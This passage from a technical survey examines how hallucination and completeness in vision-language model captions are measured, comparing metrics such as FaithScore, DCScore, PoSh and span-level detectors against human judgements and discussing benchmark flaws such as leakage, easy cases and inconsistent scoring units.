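| BLEU-4 | −0.02 | 0.34 |
| RLAIF-V | not tested | 0.35 |
| METEOR | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| FLEUR | not tested | 0.42 |
| DCScore | not tested | 0.66 |

With 500 captions, the plausible range for FaithScore's correlation is about 0.11 to 0.28. This does not overlap with the range from the earlier study, so something other than chance must explain the difference. The correlations for BLEU-4 and METEOR rose instead, from slightly negative to moderately positive, even though neither metric measures hallucination.

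The most likely reason is that the annotators were rating something broader than faithfulness. The paper does not state their criteria (and gives the number of annotators as "X", apparently an unfilled placeholder), but the ratings served to test a metric that rewards both accuracy and completeness. A person asked to rate a detailed caption would presumably mark it down for leaving out much of the image. FaithScore would not, because a caption whose claims are all true scores 1 whether it makes three claims or 30.

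A rough calculation suggests that the change from rating faithfulness to rating overall quality explains about half to four fifths of the drop from 0.48 to 0.19. It assumes that the ratings reflect accuracy and completeness equally, and that the metric's errors are unrelated to completeness. If accuracy and completeness are themselves unrelated, a perfect measure of accuracy would correlate with the ratings at only 0.71, and a metric that correlates with accuracy at 0.48, as FaithScore did in its own study, would correlate with them at 0.34. If accuracy and completeness correlate at −0.5, because captions with more details also contain more mistakes, these figures fall to 0.50 and 0.24.

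The gap between FaithScore's correlation of 0.19 and DCScore's 0.66 also has other causes. DCScore uses GPT-4o as its verifier and shows it the reference caption as well as the image. It also includes statements that don't directly describe the picture, and without them its correlation falls to 0.62. The quality of the reference matters more, since the correlation was only 0.55 with short MSCOCO-style captions as references. With references written by GPT-4o it was 0.65, almost as high as with human ones. Much of the gap therefore comes from the credit for completeness and the better verifier, but no experiment in the paper separates the two.

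In one of the paper's experiments, switching off "Omission in GT" (ground truth) lowers the correlation only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.62. The label seems to refer to correct details missing from the reference, not from the caption, so the reduced version would still penalize a caption for being incomplete.

RLAIF-V reached 0.35 on the same captions, so a metric that counts incorrect statements and gives no credit for completeness can do better than FaithScore did. FaithScore's rank correlation was 0.625 when Lee and colleagues asked people specifically which caption was more factual. Their comparison left out close pairs, which made agreement easier, but the result supports the view that agreement depends a great deal on the question raters are asked.

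### Judging mistakes and omissions separately

The obvious remedy is to ask people about accuracy and completeness separately. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *PoSh*, did this for descriptions of art. Their dataset, DOCENT, contains 1,750 paintings, sketches and sculptures from the US National Gallery of Art, each with an expert description written for people who cannot see the work. For 100 of them, the researchers generated descriptions with LLaVA-1.6-7B, Molmo-D-7B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then recruited 24 art history students and gave half of them one task and half another:

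- For the 300 fine-grained judgements, students marked the words in a generated description that were wrong and the words in the expert description that the generated one had missed. Each judgement took 18 minutes on average.
- For the 600 overall judgements, students compared two descriptions of the same work and decided which had fewer mistakes, which had fewer omissions and which was better overall. They could answer "much better", "slightly better" or "equal". Each comparison took about five minutes.

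An expert who writes such descriptions for a museum repeated 30 of the comparisons. The students' answers correlated with the expert's at 0.73 for mistakes, 0.50 for omissions and 0.49 for overall quality. People with relevant training therefore agree fairly well about which description contains more errors, but less well about which is better. Judging overall quality requires deciding how much a missing hand matters compared with a wrong color.

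PoSh is also the name of the metric that the paper introduces. It compares a generated description with the expert one in three steps:

1. A grammatical parser and a program that works out which words refer to the same thing turn each text into a scene graph of objects, attributes and relations.
2. For each part of the generated description's graph, an open language model with 14 billion parameters estimates on a scale from 1 to 5 how clearly the expert description mentions it. The model then does the reverse, looking for each part of the expert's graph in the generated description.
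3. The average in one direction measures mistakes, and the average in the other measures omissions.

Keeping the graph intact helps with errors that word matching can miss. In one of the paper's examples, a description says the central figure is pouring water, but the man pouring water is on the right. Both texts mention a central figure and a man pouring water, so a metric has to check that the two properties belong to the same person. To refer to one man among several, PoSh looks for a phrase that identifies him, such as "the man on the horse", before checking his clothes or position.

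PoSh does not use the image. When Ananthram and colleagues checked its answers by hand, they found correct details that it had counted as mistakes because the expert had omitted them.

The following table gives rank correlations (Spearman's rho) between the metrics and the students' comparisons.

| Metric | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | −0.27 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
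| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| CLIPScore | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| SPICE | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, image and reference | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| DCScore | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| PoSh | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5, image only | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5, image and reference | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

DCScore is the best of the established metrics at detecting mistakes, although it was also designed to measure completeness. Its correlation with overall quality is 0.47, well below the 0.66 from its own study. The artworks are more complicated than most photographs, and the two correlations are of different kinds, but the drop suggests that a metric's first published result may overstate its agreement with human judgement.

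Ananthram and colleagues did not test FaithScore on DOCENT because of problems with its code. The most similar metric in the table, the Davidsonian Scene Graph method, also measures only accuracy. It was almost useless here, even for mistakes, but it is usually applied to image-generation prompts of up to about three sentences, and these descriptions can run to 20. FaithScore might have done better.

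For each GPT row in the table, a prompt asked the model for three marks from 0 to 5, without listing any claims. GPT-5 detected mistakes better this way than DCScore did by checking claims with GPT-4o. Comparing DCScore with GPT-4o is fairer to the claim-by-claim approach because both use the same model. Here checking claims raised the correlation for mistakes from 0.48 to 0.54. However, GPT-4o with only the image picked the description with fewer mistakes in 63.2% of comparisons, and DCScore did so in 62.8%. A strong judge is probably as good as a list of claims for deciding which description is more accurate, though the list is still useful for finding the errors.

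PoSh's lead on omissions is partly due to the study's design. The students read the expert description before they judged, and an omission was anything in it that the generated description had missed, which is almost exactly what PoSh calculates. FaithScore had a similar advantage in the study by Jing and colleagues, although the students in PoSh's study were free to decide how serious each omission was.

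PoSh is also meant to locate the errors, which turned out to be harder than ranking descriptions. When Ananthram and colleagues compared its output with the words that students had marked, it reached an F1 of 0.58 for mistakes and 0.68 for omissions. Random marking scored about 0.50 for both. People also disagree about which words to mark, so even a perfect detector would probably not reach 1.

### Ranking models is easier than ranking answers

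Most developers use these metrics to compare models rather than individual answers. For that purpose, an average over hundreds of answers can be accurate even if the individual scores are poor. Ananthram and colleagues tested PoSh on CapArena, a collection of 5,599 human comparisons of image descriptions. PoSh agreed with people on only 59% of the comparisons, where "tie" was also a possible answer, but its ranking of the 14 models had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. Ye and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between DCScore's ranking of models on their benchmark and a ranking based on more than 1,000 human votes.

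A high correlation between rankings can also have little to do with accuracy. On CapArena, ranking models by description length alone gave a correlation of 0.71 with the human ranking, and length predicted 58.7% of the individual comparisons, nearly as many as PoSh. The people who made those comparisons evidently tended to prefer longer descriptions. On DOCENT, where the students judged art descriptions against a detailed reference, longer descriptions did slightly worse. A metric that rewards length would therefore look good on CapArena and bad on DOCENT, even if it found hallucinations equally well on both.

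Rankings of only a few models are weak evidence too. Jing and colleagues point out that FaithScore and the annotators both placed InstructBLIP above LLaVA, but a coin toss would produce the right order of two models half the time, and the human scores were almost equal. Oamen and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.80 between GPT-4o's and people's rankings of four models that describe scientific charts. That value means GPT-4o swapped two models that were adjacent in the human ranking. Four of the 24 possible rankings are at least that close to the human one, so a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six.

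Averaging removes only random errors, not a verifier's leniency towards one model, so agreement on single answers is also worth reporting. For the 120 chart descriptions, the rank correlation between Mistral Large 3's grades and people's grades was 0.65. This is more informative than the agreement over four models because it is based on far more cases.

### When easy cases inflate the agreement

A test can also make metrics look better than they are if most of its cases are easy or have the same correct label. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this when they compared several text hallucination metrics with human labels on five sets of dialogue and question-answering responses. In two of the sets, a large majority of responses had the same label. Two metrics appeared to agree with more accurate ones on these sets, but they were calling every response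 a hallucination.

The metrics also transferred badly from one dataset to another. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, had a weighted F1 (performance averaged over the two labels) between 0.74 and 0.83 on the three datasets from one benchmark, but only 0.49 and 0.53 on the two from another, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-4 was more consistent, with scores from 0.66 to 0.84. The correlations between different metrics were mostly weak. These results are for text, but FaithScore's drop from 0.48 to 0.19 fits the same pattern, and a good result on one dataset is only weak evidence that a metric is reliable.

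The same problem affects the largest collections of human ratings for image captions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, examined three of them, called Polaris, Nebula and Spica. About a quarter of the entries in each test set have the lowest possible rating, mostly because the caption plainly doesn't belong to the image. Zhang and colleagues show that Kendall's tau, in a version that allows for ties, is exactly the sum of two parts:

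$$\tau_{\text{all}} = w_{\text{det}}\,(2\,\text{AUC} - 1) + w_{\text{rank}}\,\tau_{\text{above}}$$

The first part measures how well the metric detects the captions with the lowest rating. AUC is the chance that the metric scores a randomly chosen lowest-rated caption below a randomly chosen better one. The second part measures how well the metric ranks the remaining captions. The two weights depend only on the test set.

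For the Polaris test set, the formula gives weights of about 0.45 and 0.55. Many recent metrics have an AUC of around 0.96, which contributes 0.42 to tau. If such a metric ranks the remaining captions with a tau of 0.31, that adds only 0.17, for a total of 0.59. About 70% of the total then comes from spotting captions that are obviously wrong. Hallucination in current models is rarely that obvious, so the total is a poor measure of whether a metric can distinguish a good description with one wrong detail from a good description with none.

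*BEiTScore* (2026), which introduces a small, fast metric for captions, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Leaving out one stage of the metric's training hardly changed its correlation with human ratings on six benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the benchmarks, which mostly test whether a short caption fits the image as a whole, and argues that researchers should not rely on them alone.

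The audit by Zhang and colleagues also found that test cases had leaked into training data. Several recent metrics are trained on human ratings. Because developers built the three collections partly from the same material, Spica's training set contains 68.4% of the Polaris test set, nearly always with identical ratings. A metric trained on Spica and tested on Polaris is therefore tested on many of the ratings it was trained on.

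The researchers retrained two metrics, Pearl and DENEB, with and without the duplicates. Without them, Pearl's tau on Polaris fell from 0.613 to 0.576. Almost all of the loss was on the duplicated cases, where the gap between the two versions grew with every pass through the training data, from 2.5 to 10.4 points on a 100-point scale, as one would expect if Pearl was memorizing ratings. DENEB gained less than a point from its duplicates, perhaps because its training set lists each one only once, whereas Pearl's repeats them about six times on average. Pearl ranked twelfth among the 33 metrics compared on Polaris without the duplicates, but would have ranked first with them.

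FaithScore and DCScore do not learn from human ratings, so this kind of leak cannot inflate their results directly. It can make them look worse than they are when compared with a metric trained on test data. None of the 33 metrics was a claim-level score, but three were open vision-language models that rated each caption given the image and reference captions. These judges ranked first across all captions in Polaris and Spica. Among captions above the lowest rating, they predicted a person's rating better than the average of other people's ratings did. One person's rating is noisy, so agreement among people is not a strict upper limit for a metric.

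## What does the score miss when an answer leaves things out?

FaithScore measures only precision, so an answer that makes a single true claim scores 1, while an answer with 20 true claims and one false one scores 0.95.

Jing and colleagues concede that the score can be unfair, because models often trade precision against recall. They suggest reporting the average answer length beside the score. That would expose a model that writes almost nothing, but length is only a rough guide to how much of an image an answer covers.

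Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured coverage directly in *CapProbe*. They gave a language model a caption without the image and had it answer multiple-choice questions about the image, 74 on average, with "not mentioned" as an option. Coverage is the share of questions it answered, and accuracy is the share of those answers that were correct. The table shows six of the 13 captioning models they tested.

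| Captioning model | Average length in tokens | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 173 | 36.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 50.5% | 93.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 58.3% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 409 | 59.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 409 | 66.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 561 | 73.7% | 93.3% |

A ranking by accuracy alone would put GPT-4o first among the 13 models, even though it had the lowest coverage. The two Qwen models wrote captions of the same average length, but Qwen3.5-397B's coverage was seven points higher.

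The accuracy column is not a substitute for FaithScore, however, because its questions are about things that are in the image and would not usually reveal an invented object such as a cat. The coverage figures also depend on the model that reads the captions, which may choose "not mentioned" too often.

### Precision and recall in DCScore

Ye and colleagues designed DCScore to combine precision and recall in one number. It needs a detailed reference description of each image and works in three steps:

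1. **Decomposition.** Human experts divide the reference into small units of information. A language model divides the caption sentence by sentence and labels each unit as descriptive or not.
2. **Matching.** A language model decides whether the reference mentions or implies each unit in the caption.
3. **Verification.** GPT-4o looks at the image and answers yes or no to whether each unit in the caption is correct.

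Let *P* be the units in the caption, *P*<sub>true</sub> the correct ones, *O* the units in the reference, and *Q* the caption units that match the reference. Precision, recall and F1 are then

$$s_p = \frac{|P_{\text{true}}|}{|P|} \qquad s_r = \frac{|Q| + |P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q|}{|O| + |P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\, s_p\, s_r}{s_p + s_r}$$

The term *P*<sub>true</sub> \ *Q* stands for correct units that the reference lacks. The formula adds them to both the numerator and the denominator of recall, so a caption gets credit for them.

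Suppose the reference has 20 units and two models caption the image. Every unit that matches the reference is also correct.

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the caption | 10 | 30 |
| Correct units | 9 | 24 |
| Units that match the reference | 6 | 15 |
| Correct units that the reference lacks | 3 | 9 |
| Precision | 9/10 = 0.90 | 24/30 = 0.80 |
| Recall | 9/23 = 0.39 | 24/29 = 0.83 |
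| F1 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Precision ranks Caption A first, while F1 ranks Caption B first. Which ranking is better depends on the reader. Caption B describes far more of the image but contains six false statements, compared with one in Caption A. Someone who has to act on the description without seeing the image might reasonably prefer Caption A.

Because the score credits extra details, a caption can raise its recall without covering more of the reference. If Caption A also listed 20 trivial but true details that the reference lacks, its recall would rise to 29/43, or 0.67, and its F1 to 0.79, but it would still match only six units of the reference. Repetition may also raise the score, because the matching step considers each caption unit separately, so two units that restate one fact could both match it.

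The final DCScore averages two F1 values, one for all units and one for descriptive units only, so interpretation in a caption can raise or lower the score.

### A human checklist for each image

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *VALOR-EVAL*, keep precision and recall apart, under the names faithfulness and coverage. They collected 211 images and had people list what each one shows. Depending on the group of images, the list contains objects, colors and counts, or positions and relative sizes. To provoke hallucinations, they looked for images that lack something that usually appears in such a scene. GPT-4 then extracts the same kinds of features from a model's description and matches them to the list:

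$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{direct and broader matches}}{\text{features in the description}} \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{direct matches}}{\text{features on the human list}}$$

A broader match is a vaguer term that is still true, such as "red clothes" for a red dress. It counts towards faithfulness but not coverage.

Of the ten models tested, Emu2 had the highest average faithfulness, 75.0%, and the lowest coverage, 8.1%. GPT-4V had the highest coverage, 28.0%, but the second-lowest faithfulness, 54.6%. Part of the gap in faithfulness may come from the method. VALOR-Eval checks the description against the annotators' list, not the image, so a correct detail that the annotators overlooked counts as a hallucination. A model that mentions more, as GPT-4V does, has more chances to lose faithfulness points this way.

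Emu2 accounts for nearly all of the apparent trade-off between faithfulness and coverage in these results. Across the ten models, average faithfulness and coverage have a correlation of about −0.65, but without Emu2 the correlation is about 0.03. InternLM-XComposer2, for example, beat InstructBLIP on both measures.

### What would a complete answer contain?

No description can include everything visible. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026), a paper on detailed captioning, gives the example of a caption that correctly mentions a cat on a table near a lamp but leaves out the cat's markings, the lamp's ceramic base, a notebook and the grain of the wood. A longer caption could also mention the shadows and the dust. Any measure of recall therefore needs a rule for which details a caption should include.

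Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, limit recall to salient information. They rated captions from 1 to 5 for precision and for recall. To judge recall, they imagined the picture a caption would suggest to a reader, and gave a low score if many very different pictures would fit. "There is something on something" gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall. They did not penalize captions for omitting details a reader would assume anyway, such as that a double-decker bus is red, and they deducted half a point from captions that tried to list everything.

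The raters also avoided penalizing one mistake twice. If a caption called an otter a dog, they lowered its precision but read "dog" as "otter" when judging recall. DCScore has no such rule, so the false dog lowers the caption's precision and the missing otter lowers its recall. A misidentified object can therefore lower the score more than an object the caption never mentions.

On 500 images, human captions averaged 4.35 for recall and the best model's captions averaged 3.97. The gap in precision was smaller (4.82 and 4.54). The model's captions scored higher on CIDEr, with 141.8 against 111.5 for the human captions.

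Salience also depends on the question. If a user asks only what color the man's jacket is, "Red" is a complete answer. Scored against a 20-unit description of the whole photograph, that one-unit answer would have a recall of 1/20 and an F1 of about 0.10. A long description of the street would score much better but be less useful. Coverage of the whole image is therefore a fair standard only when the user asks for a full description. Jing and colleagues' advice about length needs the same caution, because average lengths are comparable only between models that answered the same prompts.

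### Completeness for a particular question

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, write a separate standard for each question. Their benchmark, GAMUT, which Meta published in July 2026, has 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly from smart glasses. One asks what dish is in the photo, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. Each standard is a list of about 15 checks on what a good answer contains, sorted into three levels of importance: critical, valuable and background.

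Some checks allow for questions with many acceptable answers. If a user asks which dishes contain an ingredient, naming any two from a list of seven can satisfy the critical check, and each listed dish also earns credit at the next level down. Other checks test whether the steps of a process are in the right order. An earlier benchmark, FACTS Multimodal, only distinguished essential facts from non-essential ones.

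A judge model decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of these four verdicts, the score for one level of importance is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

The final score weights the three levels 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and it penalizes a contradiction more than an omission. With ten checks at one level, an answer that meets six and omits the other four scores 0.60. If the model guesses at one of the missing facts, the score rises to 0.70 if the guess is right and falls to 4/11, or 0.36, if the guess contradicts the check. Guessing raises the expected score only if the model has at least a 70% chance of being right. FaithScore also discourages guesses, but it gives a model no incentive to include facts it could state correctly.

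Omission was the main failure in all 14 models that Chen and colleagues tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with a score of 58.7%, missing 29.2% of the checks and contradicting 4.1%. GPT-4o contradicted only 3.4%, the second-lowest share of any model, but it missed 54.3% and came eighth with a score of 34.2%.

GAMUT has the opposite weakness to FaithScore, because a false statement lowers the score only if it contradicts one of the checks. An answer could identify the dish correctly and add an invented story about its origin without losing a point. Many of the missing facts also concern background knowledge about the object rather than what the photograph shows. When the researchers named the object in the question and removed the image, Gemini's score rose by 15 points to 73.7%, still more than a quarter short of full marks.

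### Who writes the reference?

A recall score counts an omission only if the reference writer included the missing detail, so short captions make poor references. In tests by Ye and colleagues, even captions by the older model InstructBLIP were better references for DCScore than short captions were.

AI models now draft many references, and a reference may favor the model that drafted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted GAMUT's checks and wrote the descriptions behind CapProbe's questions. People reviewed the results in both cases, and Gemini came first on both benchmarks. For GAMUT, Chen and colleagues also showed that Gemini did not favor itself as a judge, since Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the models in the same order and gave Gemini the same 58.7%. But fair grading doesn't remove Gemini's advantage if the checks list facts it would mention anyway. A better test would be to have another company's model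 draft checks for the same questions and see whether the ranking changes.

### Does more detail bring more hallucination?

A longer answer usually contains more false claims because it contains more claims. At a precision of 0.9, an answer with 10 claims has one false claim on average, and an answer with 50 has five. Researchers disagree about whether the share of false claims also has to rise as answers get longer.

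Early results suggested that longer answers contain more hallucinations. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that mPLUG-Owl hallucinated more as its maximum answer length rose from 128 to 1,024. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) found more hallucinated objects, as measured by CHAIR, in long captions than in short ones from the older models InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl. FaithScore also generally falls as answers mention more objects.

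*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) also found that hallucinated objects cluster near the end of descriptions, even short ones, so joining several short descriptions might not solve the problem. Early mistakes also seem to lead to later ones. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), removing hallucinated objects from the second sentence of a caption made hallucinations less likely in the sentences that followed.

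In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue that faulty measurement exaggerates the link between detail and hallucination. They had LLaVA-1.5 caption 500 MSCOCO photographs and inspected the objects that CHAIR flagged as hallucinations. More than 55% of the flags were wrong. Some were word-matching errors of the kind that Kaul and colleagues found, such as counting a car when the caption said there were no cars. In other cases, the human captions had left out a visible object, such as a laptop's keyboard or a traffic light. Detailed captions contain more of these phrases and objects, so they produce more false flags.

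This weakens the evidence from CHAIR but doesn't show that the true error rate stays flat. Showing that would require correcting the counts for short and long captions of the same images. CHAIR can also undercount errors, because it misses inventions outside its fixed list. Qiu and colleagues re-annotated 20 MSCOCO images and compared CHAIR with their own method. CHAIR overrated GPT-4V's faithfulness, at 79.3% against 69.7%, but underrated LLaVA-1.5's, at 74.3% against 81.5%.

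Feng and colleagues accept that detail is harder to get right. Models tend to describe smaller objects later in a caption, when the text they have already written can lead to errors. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 counted five people in a scene, but four when the researchers hid its first sentence. They therefore had models write several separate facts in parallel and combine them at the end. On their own CLIP-based measures, recall for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 26.07 to 26.48 and precision from 28.78 to 28.87. For MiniGPT-4, recall rose from 26.20 to 27.08, but precision fell from 26.26 to 26.10. These changes are small, and CLIP often fails to detect wrong details, so the results are weak evidence that models can add detail without hallucinating more.

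In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose that length itself is not the cause. They suggest that a model runs out of things it has recognized but keeps writing, and so adds objects that fit the context. In one test they cropped images to roughly the central third, and in another they put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes left the model with less to describe, and hallucinated objects appeared earlier in its answers. However, these tests measured where the hallucinations occurred, not how many there were.

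Their attempt to prevent hallucinations, a method called HalTrapper, is stronger evidence. To find objects the model is likely to hallucinate, HalTrapper has it continue a finished caption with "There is also" and describe what might lie outside the frame. It then makes those objects less probable when the model writes its real caption. The table compares HalTrapper with an earlier method, CODE, on captions by LLaVA-1.5. Precision and recall in the table cover only objects.

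| | Precision | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 alone | 73.7 | 80.3 | 100.8 |
| With CODE | 75.8 | 76.9 | 88.3 |
| With HalTrapper | 78.7 | 80.1 | 100.0 |

CODE made captions 12% shorter and lowered recall, so some of its gain in precision may have come from describing less. HalTrapper improved precision more than CODE did and left recall and length almost unchanged, so a model can evidently make fewer errors without losing detail.

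Better vision can improve both factuality and coverage. *HallE-Control* (2023) found that higher image resolution reduced hallucination and increased the number of real objects in captions, presumably because the model could see small things instead of guessing at them. *ReflectCAP* (2026) reports gains in both without changing the model. It analyzes what a model tends to invent and overlook, then gives the model notes on both when it writes a caption. Across eight models, this produced some of the best available combinations of factuality and coverage.

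Training can still push a model to leave facts out. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, giving each caption a single overall reward cut hallucination sharply but often increased the number of missing facts. Rewards for individual claims gave developers more control over this trade-off, and one version reduced hallucination without a large increase in omissions.

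## Can the hallucinated words themselves be located?

In claim-level scoring, the verifier checks sentences that the decomposer wrote, not the sentences in the answer. If it rejects "There is a bench", someone correcting the answer still has to work out which of the answer's words to delete. Other detectors skip the rewriting and mark the faulty words directly. Researchers call a marked stretch of words or characters a span.

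Such a detector might mark "green" and "under the bench" in "A man in a green jacket stands beside a bicycle, and a dog is asleep under the bench". An application could show those words in red, and a training method could penalize only them. The detector also uses no decomposer, which could distort the result by inventing, repeating or missing claims.

Omissions, however, leave no words to mark. If an answer leaves out a car that is about to hit the bicycle, nothing in the text is wrong. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* therefore limits its task to whether an answer is correct and ignores how much of the image it covers. A claim-level method can at least compare the answer's claims with a list of what the answer should contain, as DCScore does.

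False implications are hard to locate for a similar reason. In the earlier example "A person is walking their dog while skating", each phrase can match the picture even though the whole sentence is false. An annotator could mark "while", "their" or the whole sentence. A verifier that judges the whole sentence can just reject it. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *HalluWord* when they labelled 92,046 answers word by word. They discarded 177 because the errors ran through long passages and reviewers could not pin them to particular words. That is only 0.19%, but the answers they kept average about nine words, and longer answers would probably produce more such cases.

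Marked words are also a poor way to count errors, because one error can span several words. If a model says "Yes, there is a car" and there is no car, the rules for HalluWord mark both "Yes" and "car", although the answer makes only one false claim. Similarly, a wrong "in front of" is one error but takes up three words.

### From planted errors to the models' own

Gunjal and colleagues first released their labelled image descriptions in 2023 as M-HalDetect. The labels apply to whole segments, so one wrong color can make an entire segment count as inaccurate. Later datasets have finer labels and differ from one another in where their errors come from. The table follows a comparison by Shi and colleagues and counts only the answers used for testing.

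| Dataset | Year | Answers | Unit | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalLoc | 2025 | 15,154 | token | planted |
| MHALO | 2025 | 2,155 | token | planted, and models' own |
| HalluScope | 2026 | 733 | span | planted, and models' own |
| SHEEP | 2026 | 4,898 | span | written by people, and models' own |
| HalluWord | 2026 | 9,000 | word | models' own |

ZINA, a 2026 method for detecting and correcting errors, comes with another collection, VisionHall, which contains annotated descriptions from twelve models.

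*HalluScope* uses both kinds of error in its training data. A model first answered questions from eight existing datasets. Gemini 3 Pro then rewrote part of each correct answer to insert an error of a chosen type, and marked the model's own errors in each wrong answer. This produced nearly 30,000 examples.

Researchers who plant errors know exactly where each one is and can produce as many examples of a rare type as they need. But a planted error may differ from the surrounding text in ways that a detector can learn to recognize without using the image. The detector could then do well on planted errors but badly on real ones.

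Results from Shi and colleagues fit that concern. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states as it processes an answer. They trained each probe on one model's states and tested it on five others. On HalLoc's planted errors, the probes reached an average F1 of 84.9 out of 100. On the models' own errors in HalluWord, the average for each source model was between 49 and 54. The comparison is only suggestive, because the datasets contain different questions and answers and the HalLoc probes had about six times as many training examples.

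The SHEEP dataset, from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, contains answers that people wrote with deliberate mistakes and answers from five vision-language models, with images and questions drawn from the same sources. The researchers asked a separate copy of Gemma 3, one of the five models, to identify the type of error, if any, in each answer. Its classification matched that of at least one annotator for 66% of the human-written answers, but for only 46% to 57% of the model-written answers, depending on the model. One reason may be that the human writers were told to include a single type of mistake that readers could discover from the image, a rule that models don't follow.

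Even the models' own errors are not a sample of everyday use, because SHEEP and HalluWord both draw on HaloQuest, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Some of these questions ask about something that is not in the picture. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination detection in text, would call such data semi-natural, because the errors are genuine but the conditions make them more common. In HalluWord's test set, 57% of the answers contain at least one hallucinated word, a rate that depends on the choice of questions as well as on the models.

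### One prediction, several scores

To evaluate a detector, researchers compare the text it marked with the text that annotators marked. A common measure is intersection over union (IoU), usually computed on characters. If *R* is the set of characters that the annotators marked and *P* is the set that the detector marked, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R \cap P|}{|R \cup P|}$$

Word-level F1 treats each word as a separate decision. *TP* is the number of hallucinated words that the detector marked, *FP* is the number of sound words it marked, and *FN* is the number of hallucinated words it missed:

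$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Suppose an annotator marks "green" and "under the bench" in the example sentence, and a detector marks "green jacket" and "bench". Counting spaces, the annotator marked 20 characters and the detector 17. Both marked the ten characters in "green" and "bench", so the union is 27 characters and the IoU is 10/27, or 0.37. Counting by word instead, the detector found two of the four hallucinated words, missed "under" and "the", and wrongly marked "jacket", so its F1 is 4/(4 + 1 + 2), or 0.57.

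A second annotator might mark only "green" and "bench", which fits HalluWord's instructions to mark the smallest word that carries the error. The same detector output then gets different scores. The table adds two measures that count whole spans. One requires identical boundaries. The other, which *HalluScope* adapts from MHALO, counts two spans as a match if the words they share make up at least half of the words they cover together.

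| Measure | "green", "under the bench" | "green", "bench" |
|---|---|---|
| Spans with identical boundaries, F1 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Characters, IoU | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Words, F1 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Spans with half their words in common, F1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The detector found both errors, but its score can be anything from 0 to 1. In a similar demonstration, Belikova and Rykov scored one prediction against annotations of characters, words, named entities and sentences, using the usual metric for each. The results ranged from 0.27 to 1.00, although all four count as "span-level" evaluation.

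Published numbers differ partly because some papers report F1 and others report IoU. For a single comparison in the same units, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67 describe the same performance. Papers also average differently. HalluWord's F1 pools the words from all of a model's answers, which gives long answers more weight, whereas an IoU averaged over answers weights each answer equally.

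Belikova and Rykov measured how much the boundaries matter in practice using 154 English texts from Mu-SHROOM, an earlier dataset without images in which many people had marked each text. Among pairs of annotators who had both marked something but not exactly the same thing, 22% had marks where one person's fit inside the other's, as "bench" fits inside "under the bench". The researchers then treated each annotator in turn as a detector. They compared that person's marks with two references, the characters that most of the other annotators had marked and the characters that at least one of them had marked.

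| Metric | Marked by most others | Marked by any other |
|---|---|---|
| Spans with identical boundaries, F1 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Characters, IoU | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Characters, F1 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which accepts a predicted span if it lies entirely inside a reference span. In the example, it would accept "bench" as a match for "under the bench" but reject "green jacket" as a match for "green". This makes sense if a reference span marks the region that contains an error and a detector may point to a smaller part of it. But a detector can get a perfect score by marking a single character inside every reference span. When Belikova and Rykov tried this, the IoU was 0.03. They recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with a measure of overlap.

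The IoU figures also help in judging automatic detectors. Human annotators averaged only 0.56 when each was compared with the majority of the others, so a detector with an IoU of 0.5 is much closer to human performance than it may seem, at least on data like these.

### Disagreement among SHEEP's annotators

SHEEP contains 20,000 answers in English, French, Italian and Chinese. The five models wrote 18,400 of them. The other 1,600 began as 400 answers written by people, 100 in each language, which the researchers translated into the other three languages and corrected by hand. Half of the models' answers are a random sample. Gemma 3 picked the other half from answers that seemed to contain errors, favoring rarer types such as miscounting and misread text.

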